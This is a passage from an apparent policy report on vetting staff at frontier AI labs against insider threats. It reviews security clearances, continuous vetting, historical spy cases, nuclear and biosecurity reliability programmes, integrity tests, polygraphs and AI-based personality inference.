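Microsoft's "digital escorts" showed how a personnel rule can fail even when everyone follows it. The US Department of Defense requires people who handle its sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers in China and elsewhere to help maintain the department's cloud systems. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes how a foreign engineer explained the task to an escort in the United States, who held a security clearance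 and entered the engineer's commands into the government system. Many escorts were former soldiers with little software experience, and one job advert offered pay starting at $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious, "but we really can't tell". Microsoft said that escorts received training and that it had other safeguards. Within days of the article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for those systems.

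The escorts' clearances were evidence of their loyalty, but the job also required them to recognise a harmful command. Two-person control over weights has the same weakness if the second person approves requests they do not understand. A language model that explains each command to the escort before the command runs might help more than deeper vetting of the escort or the engineer, as long as the engineer could not mislead the model too.

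### What others ask of them

RAND's 2024 report on weights included insider-threat programmes among its main recommendations. Its 2026 report on protecting know-how sets out five further levels, which add to the measures for weights. In that report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list these personnel measures:

| Level for know-how | Personnel measures added at that level |
|---|---|
| 1 | None specific to know-how |
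| 2 | Security training; exit procedures for leavers; protected channels for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new hires; spot checks on compliance; software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Insider-risk surveillance; duty to report relationships; strict rules on foreign travel; compulsory holidays and job rotation; review of publications and social media use |
| 5 | Government clearance or equivalent for some know-how; no remote work; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

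The vetting and monitoring that Anthropic describes, and the tools named in OpenAI's job advert, correspond roughly to RAND's third level. RAND thinks labs could probably start on that level now. The next two levels would change researchers' daily lives, and RAND expects some of their measures to need government help. The compulsory holidays at the fourth level may expose a fraud that needs constant attention, because someone else takes over the work.

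The 20 experts in RAND's workshop rated recruitment, pressure and careless talk among the most serious threats to know-how, but they disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile. The report's main defence against an employee planted by a foreign state is dividing up information so that no single person can obtain all of it. It describes clearance as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

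The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made in a White House accord in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Any common rules on personnel would have to come from those standards, because forming a safety team or hiring an auditor does not amount to vetting staff. The standards could specify how a company decides who may access its weights, or cover only model testing and record-keeping.

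## What has government security clearance achieved?

If the White House accord produces common rules for staff at AI companies, the people who write them will probably start from the security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. The US Department of Defense alone had roughly four million clearance holders in 2021, according to Air Force Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). No other vetting system has as long a public record, but most of the figures measure how fast it works and very few measure whom it stops.

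### How a Top Secret clearance works

A candidate for a security clearance needs a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, and must normally be a US citizen. For Top Secret, the highest of the three basic levels, the candidate completes Standard Form 86, the model for the "Private SF-86" in the task force's draft standard. The form covers ten years of homes and jobs, along with relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on it is a federal crime.

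The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DCSA carries out about two million background investigations a year, 95 per cent of the government's total. An investigator interviews the candidate, speaks to colleagues, neighbours and referees, and compares the form with police, court, credit and employment records. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test, whose accuracy scientists dispute.

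A separate official, the adjudicator, assesses the file using thirteen guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that count against a candidate and facts that reduce the concern. For example, large debts count against a candidate, but less if they came from a medical emergency and the candidate is paying them off.

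The adjudicator must then judge the "whole person", considering how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and how likely they are to repeat it. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. Two adjudicators could reasonably disagree about the same file. An AI model trained on their past decisions would learn how adjudicators decide rather than which candidates went on to spy.

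According to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and defence contractors, 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. In slides for contractors, DCSA (2021) listed five grounds for denying or revoking a clearance: criminal conduct, finances, personal conduct, drugs, and alcohol. The list did not include foreign influence, one of the guidelines closest to espionage. Most of the people the system turns away therefore seem to have ordinary reliability problems, which may have little to do with betrayal.

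A contractor's employee who faces being denied a clearance receives a written statement of reasons, can answer it and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals also checks these statements, and over one year it rejected 90 of the 1,024 it reviewed, almost 9 per cent, as factually or legally inaccurate. Courts rarely reconsider the final decision, so employees depend heavily on these internal checks to correct mistakes.

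Clearance is slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026 that contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Opening the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) found that, across the government, the fastest 90 per cent of comparable cases took 148 days in early 2026, down from 206 a year before but still about twice the target of 75. About 80 per cent of new staff start work sooner, after a preliminary decision based on their form, their fingerprints and a few databases.

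Money would not be a serious obstacle for a lab. DCSA has charged agencies roughly $5,000 to $6,000 per Top Secret investigation in recent years, so investigating 2,000 people would cost at most about $12 million.

Britain's nearest equivalent is Developed Vetting, for people who need frequent access to Top Secret material. UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, checks criminal, credit and MI5 records, and an investigator questions the applicant at length about family, money and relationships. The process does not normally include a polygraph test. Serving staff who lose their clearance can appeal to an independent panel, but outside applicants cannot.

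### Continuous vetting

Until recently, US officials re-examined people with Top Secret clearance about every five years and people with Secret clearance every ten. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these periodic reviews with continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors' staff must still update their questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026).

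Software now checks seven kinds of information: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. When it raises an alert, staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide whether to help the clearance holder resolve the problem, suspend the clearance or revoke it.

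The clearest benefit is earlier warning. In DCSA's 2021 figures, problems surfaced 2 years and 7 months before the next review was due for people with Top Secret clearance, and 7 years and 1 month before it for those with Secret clearance. In one case, the software found a warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before anyone would otherwise have looked. The same figures include 44,000 valid alerts about 16,000 people, with most alerts concerning crime or money. About 19,000 alerts, or 43 per cent, required action and contained information new to the agency. The clearance holders or someone else had already reported much of the rest.

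The number of alerts has since grown faster than the capacity to resolve them. Czyz testified that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting a full follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within one quarter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and rated 92 per cent low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. An open alert can stop an employee moving to a new project, even if it later turns out to be trivial, and contractors complain that nobody can tell them how long a decision will take.

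A lab would have far fewer alerts than the government. The recruitment blog post *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* puts the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 people on its list would get about 11 a quarter, which one analyst could read without AI. The government needs automated triage mostly because it screens so many people. AI would be more useful to a lab for searching sources that the government's software does not cover, such as the company registers that might have exposed Ding.

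The government already uses a service called eVetting to adjudicate simpler cases without manual review, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies used it by mid-2026. It is unclear how much of this involves machine learning, since fixed rules can approve a file that raises no concerns. DCSA is also trying newer AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official as saying the agency wanted it to "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The Council's progress report gives processing times but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the faster decisions are as good as the slower ones.

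### What the auditors found

The National Background Investigation Services, the computer system meant to support all this, is years late. The Pentagon began building it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but now aims for late 2027. By 2024 the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. For now, continuous vetting runs on older systems, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted it.

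The statistics are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 per cent of the data that agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was inaccurate or incomplete. It also found that 86 per cent of the figures on processing times were wrong, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. The Council's two documents for the same quarter of 2026 give different figures for DCSA's pending investigations, 121,000 in one and more than 152,000 in the other.

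Vetting can find a problem without anyone acting on it. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security disputes this and says it is "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees went years without appropriate vetting.

### Five people who held clearances

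The best-known American spies and leakers of the past forty years had all passed vetting.

| Person | What somebody had noticed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA; spied for Moscow, 1985–94 | Heavy drinking; a colleague reported in 1989 that he was living beyond his means | The CIA was slow to trace the money; he passed two polygraphs while spying |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI; spied for Moscow at intervals, 1979–2001 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised a concern in 1990; he broke into a colleague's computer | The FBI never gave him a polygraph; he paid Soviet cash into an account in his own name |
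| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency; spied for Cuba, 1985–2001 | A colleague's suspicions led to an interview in 1996 | Cuba had recruited her before she joined; she spied out of conviction, so there was little money to trace; she passed a polygraph |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor; leaked files in 2013 | A security violation during his earlier work for the CIA | The 2011 reinvestigation did not properly check the violation and drew on few people who knew him |
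| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard; leaked files, 2022–23 | A school suspension over remarks about weapons; supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job | He got his clearance despite the suspension; members of his unit did not report all they knew, and he kept his access |

In every case, somebody had noticed something before the arrest or the leak. Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira gave their colleagues strong reasons to look further, but their organisations responded weakly. A weak organisational response is the last factor in Shaw and Sellers's critical path. Better software would not have made Teixeira's supervisors take away his access.

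Continuous vetting might have flagged Ames, who paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and perhaps Hanssen, because of his bank deposits. It would probably have found nothing on Montes. She was the only one of the five who joined in order to spy, so she was the one initial vetting most needed to catch. Snowden copied files inside the NSA's own network, which a check of outside records could not have revealed.

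### Why the failures do not measure the system

A list of famous spies doesn't show how well vetting works. Nearly everyone with access to secrets holds a clearance, so nearly all the spies on the list will be people whom vetting failed to stop, whether it stops one would-be spy in ten or nine in ten. The list omits people who wanted to sell secrets but never applied because they dreaded the questionnaire. It also omits applicants who were rejected over debts, and nobody learns whether they would have become spies.

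No government will give Top Secret access to a random sample of rejected applicants to see what they do, so the closest evidence comes from military waivers. The US armed forces normally reject people with serious criminal records but admit some after an individual review. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018) compared these recruits with others among 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. Recruits with felony records were no more likely to leave because of poor performance and were promoted faster, but they were slightly more likely to commit an offence while serving.

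That is some evidence that rejecting everyone with a record would exclude good people, and that careful individual review can identify many of them. It doesn't show how well vetting prevents espionage, because the reviewers chose which applicants to admit and spying is far too rare to show up in such a comparison. No public study appears to have isolated the effect of clearances on espionage.

DCSA could learn more without taking such risks. It could plant known problems in test files and count how many its investigators and software find, or have two adjudicators decide the same case separately and compare their decisions. Both tests would reveal errors that the agency can correct, though they would not show who becomes a spy. In its plan for 2026, DCSA promises to make its gains in speed permanent and "prove the quality behind them", which suggests that it does not think it has proved that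 quality yet.

### How the nuclear industry vets its staff

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants and vet their own workers under federal rules, so their position is closer to an AI lab's. Before someone can enter a plant's protected area without an escort, the operator checks their identity, work history, credit and reputation, and obtains their criminal record from the FBI. The worker also takes a written psychological test. A clinician interviews anyone whose answers raise a concern and everyone in certain critical jobs.

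Checks continue after hiring. Workers face random drug and alcohol tests and must report their own arrests. The operator trains everyone to recognise and report worrying behaviour, and a supervisor reviews each worker every year. Operators share their decisions, so someone refused by one plant cannot simply apply to another. Anyone refused can ask for a review by a manager who had no part in the decision.

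The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is stricter and covers fewer people, mainly those who handle nuclear weapons or large quantities of the material for making them. They must already hold the department's highest clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff examine their physical and mental health, and a security official checks their file before a manager renews their certification. If a supervisor becomes worried about someone, the programme can take them off sensitive work immediately while it investigates. The removal is temporary and does not count as a finding against them.

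Both schemes look for exhaustion, illness and addiction as well as disloyalty. They match the critical path better than a one-off investigation does, partly because the observers know the worker and can see a change. Both also include instructions for managers on what to do next. But people who could lose their job over a psychological problem have a reason to hide it, and a supervisor would see little to report in an infiltrator with steady habits.

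There is little evidence that these programmes prevent sabotage or theft, just as there is little for clearances. In August 2014 someone at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, where staff also undergo security checks, drained the oil from a turbine, causing more than $100 million of damage. Years later, investigators had still not publicly identified the culprit.

### What a private lab could copy

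A lab could adopt several of these practices without government help. It could ask supervisors to review staff every year, require staff to report approaches from foreign officials, and set up a fast, reversible way to suspend access. Suspension works best if it carries no stigma, because managers hesitate to use a measure that ruins a career. Supervisors would need a narrow list of things to report, such as unexplained interest in other teams' files. If they are told only to watch for odd behaviour, they will mostly report researchers who keep strange hours or argue a lot.

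The investigation itself is harder to copy. A private investigator can search court records and speak to referees, but has no access to the government's intelligence files or terrorism databases, and only limited access to criminal records. Nuclear operators get FBI checks because a federal law provides for them, and Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI labs. Lying to a private employer is not usually a crime, so a "Private SF-86" would deter lying less than the original does.

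Foreign staff are also hard to screen. The clearance system mostly avoids this problem by admitting only citizens, but a lab that did the same would lose many of its best researchers and have to contend with laws on citizenship discrimination. If it keeps them, it has to investigate their past in countries where records are hard to obtain and where an enquiry might alert the local intelligence service.

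An employee whom a lab rejects has no right to a hearing like a defence contractor's unless the lab creates one. Labs have good reason to do so, because the 90 faulty statements of reasons came from a large agency with written guidelines and long experience. A lab's new vetting team, working partly from AI summaries, has no reason to expect fewer errors.

A lab would also have to protect the answers its researchers give during vetting. In 2015 intruders breached the US government's personnel systems and exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. A lab's records of its researchers' debts, affairs and relatives abroad would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach, so a badly protected vetting programme could create insider threats.

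### Should the government clear lab staff?

Some people want the government to do the vetting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that labs close to superhuman AI would need intense vetting and security clearances. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), more modestly suggests wider access to government vetting as one form of voluntary cooperation, alongside shared intelligence and security testing. But it rates voluntary cooperation as a whole low for security, because companies can choose whether to take part.

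The best argument for government vetting is that the government may be the only party that knows the decisive fact about an applicant. If an intelligence service has seen an applicant meet a foreign spy's handler, no commercial background check will reveal it, with or without AI. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about the methods foreign services are using against their company. If several labs relied on the same clearance decision, an infiltrator caught at one could not move to another undetected.

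The cases of Ding and Alfozan give this argument some support. Both are foreign nationals, so a rule that only people with clearances may do such work would have excluded them. But it would have done so because of their nationality, without anyone having to detect wrongdoing. It would also have excluded every honest colleague who was a foreign national, and it would not have excluded an American like Ames.

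Another objection is that an eight-month wait is long in an industry where a new model can be out of date before a researcher is cleared to work on it. Preliminary decisions would shorten the wait, but they would also remove much of the protection when the person will handle raw weights.

Clearances would also give the government a say in who builds frontier AI, and it can revoke them for reasons other than security. Defence contractors told NISPPAC that they still had no official guidance on executive orders, some dating from January 2025, including on the removal of clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. A researcher who criticised the government, or whose employer was in a dispute with it, might reasonably worry about whether their clearance would be renewed.

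A narrower arrangement would avoid some of these drawbacks. The government could check the names of the few people who handle raw weights, including foreign nationals, against its own files and tell the lab only whether it had a concern. The lab would still make the decision, but often without seeing the evidence, and the person being checked would have almost no way to answer it.

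## Can personality tests and lie detectors predict betrayal?

A security clearance is based mostly on records and on what other people say about a candidate, so it reveals little about someone who hasn't yet done anything worth recording. To learn more, some employers use personality tests to look for a disposition to misbehave, or lie detectors to look for signs that a person is hiding something. Psychologists have studied both for decades, and their results also matter for AI tools because developers often train such tools to reproduce questionnaire scores.

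### How an integrity test works

An integrity test is a questionnaire that employers use to predict theft and other misconduct at work. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a study for PERSEREC, describes two kinds. An overt test asks directly about dishonesty, for instance how common the applicant thinks theft is or how severely a company should punish it. Some overt tests also ask what the applicant has stolen. A personality-based test asks about reliability, self-control and attitudes to rules without revealing its purpose. Ones and colleagues suspect that both kinds mainly measure conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable.

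To validate a test, researchers compare people's scores with their misconduct. The most informative method is to test job applicants and wait to see which of those hired get into trouble. A quicker method is to test current staff and ask them at the same sitting what they have done wrong. This tends to produce higher correlations, partly because someone who is frank in one half of a questionnaire will probably be frank in the other.

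Researchers then usually correct the coefficient upwards, because two things lower the measured correlation. Employers' records capture misconduct imperfectly, and the people a company hires differ less from one another than its applicants did. Both corrections are reasonable in principle, but they depend on estimates that researchers can dispute.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, by Ones and colleagues, combined 665 validity coefficients covering 576,464 data points. The average corrected coefficient for misconduct of all kinds was 0.47, which is high for a questionnaire. Much of the data came from test publishers, some of it as unpublished computer printouts.

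*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. It kept 104 studies and found a validity of 0.32. In both analyses, the result depended heavily on who reported the misconduct.

| How researchers measured misconduct | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.47 | 0.32 |
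| The person's own admissions | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Records or other people's reports | 0.32 | 0.15 for employee records; 0.11 for other people's reports |

A lab would care most about theft by people who took the test as applicants. Ones and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.13 for theft that somebody else detected. This figure is lowered by the many thieves who escape detection, but the researchers calculated that the true value would be no more than about 0.20 even if the theft records were very unreliable.

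Some of their other results are hard to believe. For overt tests given to current employees, the coefficient with recorded misconduct was 0.09 when the researchers gave the test first and waited for misconduct, and 0.94 when they collected test scores and misconduct records at the same time. A coefficient of 0.94 would make a questionnaire nearly as good as watching the person at work. This gap suggests that a study's design can affect the result more than the test does.

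Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found a coefficient of 0.27 for job performance in studies by test publishers, against 0.12 in studies by other researchers. That gap is for job performance rather than theft, but it gives an employer a reason to ask who funded the studies behind a test.

In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) objected that the meta-analysis contained coding errors and unfairly implied that publishers produce biased research. They also thought it was wrong to leave out laboratory experiments, comparisons of offenders with other people, and studies that followed a whole workplace over time. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) added that the new database was incomplete and included scales that were not integrity tests.

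Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the types of study they had excluded gave coefficients as high as 0.80 because they compared integrity tests with polygraph results instead of behaviour at work. The stricter analysis seems the better guide for a lab, which needs to predict conduct. Neither side denies that the tests have some connection with misconduct.

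Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later tried to settle the matter, but only for job performance. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, they argued that psychologists had routinely overcorrected validity coefficients. For integrity tests, they re-estimated the older result at 0.44 and the newer one at 0.18. Each came from about two dozen studies of applicants, with roughly 7,000 people in total. Nobody has explained the difference, so they averaged the two to get 0.31.

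To see what the coefficients for misconduct mean in practice, suppose that 1,000 people take a test, 50 of them later commit serious misconduct, and the employer looks closely at the 100 people with the worst scores. A useless test would put 5 of the 50 offenders in that group. If scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow a bell curve, a test with a coefficient of 0.15 would put about 8 there, and a test with a coefficient of 0.32 would put about 13 there and miss the other 37.

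Ones and colleagues reject the complaint that such tests turn away too many honest people. They argue that a company with 100 applicants for 20 jobs has to turn away 80 anyway, and a valid test makes its choice slightly better. This is a fair argument about hiring if a lab has plenty of equally good candidates. It doesn't apply to a researcher who already has access to the weights and would lose it because of a score.

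### From shoplifting to espionage

About three-quarters of the coefficients that Ones and colleagues collected came from service industries, especially shops. The typical offender in this research took stock or cash, missed shifts or broke rules. Few frontier researchers would steal from a till, and a disciplined spy might well pass a test that detects carelessness. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, had a reputation as an excellent analyst. Spying out of conviction takes patience and attention to detail, which are close to the traits that earn good scores on these tests.

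One result in the older analysis is encouraging for labs. The coefficient for misconduct was 0.68 in complex jobs, higher than in simple ones. This surprised Ones and colleagues, who speculated that people in complex jobs have more chances to misbehave because they work with less supervision. But the figure came from only 21 coefficients and 2,246 people, and it still concerned ordinary misconduct.

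Researchers would need to validate a test for espionage on spies, and there are too few of them. Most of the 209 people in PERSEREC's collection of espionage cases never took the same test. A developer could give a questionnaire to everyone with access to frontier model weights and, after ten years, still not have seen enough thefts to calculate how well the answers predict theft.

### Narcissists, psychopaths and Machiavellians

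Some security specialists would prefer to look for malice directly. One proposal is for labs to screen new staff for "dark personality traits". *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, summarises the traits that psychologists usually mean by this. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Researchers often add sadism, which is pleasure in other people's suffering. Everyone has these traits to some degree.

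Some evidence links personality to insider crime, but it comes from imagined crimes. Forsyth, Ewens and Anglim (2026), in *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, gave 470 people personality questionnaires and then three short stories about espionage, computer sabotage and fraud. Participants rated how likely they would be to do the same, and Machiavellianism correlated at 0.49 with these ratings. People also said they were more willing to commit fraud or sabotage if they imagined having a grievance or facing dismissal. Someone who admits to manipulating colleagues may simply be more willing to admit to an imaginary crime, so 0.49 probably exaggerates the link with real conduct.

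Results from real security work are weaker. *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* compared psychological assessments with the protective measures that security staff took. It concluded that broad assessments may have little practical value, and that its results did not support excluding anyone based on them alone. It suggested that narrower measures of integrity, conscientiousness or harmful traits may work better. It added that basic assessments may still have limited value in very sensitive workplaces as part of a wider evaluation.

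People can fake their answers on any questionnaire. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness than people with nothing at stake. Ones and colleagues reply that integrity tests predict misconduct among real applicants, who have every reason to fake, so faking cannot make the tests useless. That is reassuring about the average applicant for a supermarket job, but much less so about the few people who have a plan to hide and perhaps a foreign service to coach them. Chatbots can now coach anyone. Phillips and Robie (2024), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, asked AI models to answer personality tests as the ideal job candidate would. GPT-4 outscored students given the same instructions, even on a format meant to make faking harder.

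### The proposal for tests that nobody can cheat

Althaus and Baumann accept that clever, malevolent people can lie their way through questionnaires and interviews. People diagnosed as psychopaths are often impulsive and already in trouble, whereas the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid attention. Althaus and Baumann therefore call for research into "manipulation-proof" measures, which they would use to screen people in unusually powerful positions. Their main concern is dictators and others who might misuse advanced technology, not the theft of model weights.

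Althaus and Baumann suggest two ways to screen people. An employer could ask former colleagues to rate a person, though a skilled manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Scientists might also develop measures of brain activity that detect, for example, a lack of distress at the sight of someone in pain. Developing such a measure requires known examples, but those available are mostly diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the people it would have to catch. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that governments could misuse a test to brand opponents as psychopaths, that testing would mean judging people by traits they cannot change, and that the results would sometimes be wrong.

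A follow-up essay, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, lists AI lab staff among the groups to test. It argues that even noisy screening is probably better than none, and that organisations could start by treating the results as one input among several. It points out that US agencies already use polygraphs despite their unreliability.

A psychologist whose doctorate was on reducing this kind of faking replied that they had become much more pessimistic while working on it. They said measures that are hard to cheat tend to be much noisier, so an easily faked questionnaire often still predicts an individual's behaviour better. A stronger signal might require something as invasive as collecting everything a person has written online. Another commenter agreed that questionnaires are useless for screening but wanted more research on brain and eye measures, and on covert tests like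 those some police forces use, in which an officer faces a temptation without knowing it is staged.

The covert test seems the most relevant to a lab, because it measures conduct. A lab could arrange for a stranger to offer an engineer money for internal files and see whether the engineer reports it. But researchers who discovered that their employer had staged such an offer might assume the next genuine one was also a test and ignore it. The theory behind the proposal also fits the known cases poorly. Ding may have been greedy and deceitful, but nothing on the public record suggests sadism or psychopathy, and many of the spies in PERSEREC's files acted out of loyalty to another country.

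### The advice on staff who handle dangerous pathogens

Biologists faced much the same choice after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent them, but he died in 2008 before any trial. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens should go through a reliability programme like the ones for people who work with nuclear weapons.

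NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the qualities the board wanted in people with such access, including emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. It reports that some were exceedingly difficult to measure objectively, and that it was unclear whether people who lacked them were more likely to become insider threats. The board also found no objective criteria for turning assessment results into a decision about someone.

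The board's members debated psychological testing vigorously. They accepted that a battery of tests often detects major mental illness, and that airlines, nuclear plants and elite military units have good reasons to use one. Subtler problems were harder to detect, and identifying someone with malevolent intent appeared "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". The board advised against a compulsory national programme. It feared that talented young scientists would choose less intrusive fields, and that isolating those who stayed from their colleagues might even raise the risk from insiders. It recommended better background checks and a culture in which staff take responsibility for security.

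The Ivins case gives some support to the other side. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who later reviewed his medical records concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance. But the evidence was in records that nobody had properly examined, so the case supports background checks more than personality tests. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) also considers how institutions might monitor staff after screening them.

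An AI lab should take the board's advice seriously because pathogen research, like AI research, depends on scarce, internationally mobile scientists who are used to openness. The board stressed that most dangerous pathogens occur in nature, so perfect security in laboratories would remove only part of the danger. But frontier weights exist only where a developer has put them, so stopping insiders would achieve more.

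### How a polygraph examination works

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while a person answers questions. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so the examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions. In one common method, the examiner discusses every question with the person before attaching the sensors, then asks a mix of two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter being investigated, such as whether the person has given secrets to a foreign government. Comparison questions are vague and uncomfortable, such as whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them. In theory, a truthful person will react more strongly to the comparison questions, and a guilty one to the relevant questions. Afterwards, the examiner asks the person to explain any strong reactions.

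An innocent person may also react strongly to an accusation of spying, and a guilty person can learn to produce a reaction to the comparison questions by biting their tongue or doing mental arithmetic. Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) spent no more than half an hour teaching these techniques to volunteers who had committed a mock crime, and about half of the volunteers beat the test.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the most thorough review of polygraph research. It was published by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and found 57 studies of acceptable quality. In the median laboratory experiment, a randomly chosen liar had an 86 per cent chance of appearing more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The council described this as well above chance but well below perfection.

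Nearly all of those studies concerned a specific event, such as a theft. Screening asks broad questions about acts that may never have happened, and the council expected the polygraph to be less accurate there. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for security screening of federal employees, and illustrated this with the false alarms among 10,000 hypothetical employees.

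Officials who defend the polygraph often point to confessions. Some people admit to drug use, undisclosed foreign contacts or mishandled documents because they expect the machine to expose them, and others may never apply for the same reason. The council accepted that this happens, but noted that it depends on what people believe about the machine and is not evidence that the machine works. An employer who relies on this effect has to keep staff from learning how inaccurate the test is, which would be difficult when the staff are AI researchers. US federal law also prevents most private employers from using lie detectors.

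### Voices and eyes

Voice-stress software is cheaper, because it needs only a microphone. Its sellers claim it picks up changes in the voice that accompany lying. Damphousse (2008), in a study for the US National Institute of Justice, tested two leading programs on 319 people recently arrested in Oklahoma. Interviewers asked about recent drug use, and urine tests showed who had lied. On average, the programs caught 15 per cent of the liars and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the truthful people, which is only slightly better than picking people at random.

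The same study produced some of the best evidence that a lie detector can make people more honest even if it can't detect lies. Only 14 per cent of the people questioned with the software lied about their drug use, compared with 40 per cent in an earlier study at the same jail without it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the software's presence changed what people said.

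Eye-tracking tests have done better in the laboratory. The person reads statements on a screen and marks them true or false while a camera records pupil size and reading patterns. In *Lyin' Eyes* (2012), Cook and colleagues told some volunteers to commit a mock crime, then correctly classified 85 per cent of participants as guilty or innocent. Much of the supporting research comes from people who helped develop the test. The laboratory figure also may not hold for real insiders, because an engineer who has spent months planning a theft has much more reason to prepare for the test than a student who was told to take $20.

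### Personality scores from AI

An AI tool can estimate someone's personality without a questionnaire. Developers collect writing, recordings or videos from people whose personality scores they know, and train a model to predict the scores. A large language model can also make the estimate from text without special training. Either way, a lab could assess thousands of people from material it already holds.

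Language models have so far been only modestly accurate at inferring personality from text. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave OpenAI's models the Facebook posts of 1,000 people. The inferred traits had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three newer models on transcripts of 555 interviews. The best correlation was 0.27, and the models tended to rate people as moderate or high on every trait. The models gave similar answers when asked twice, and a security team could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

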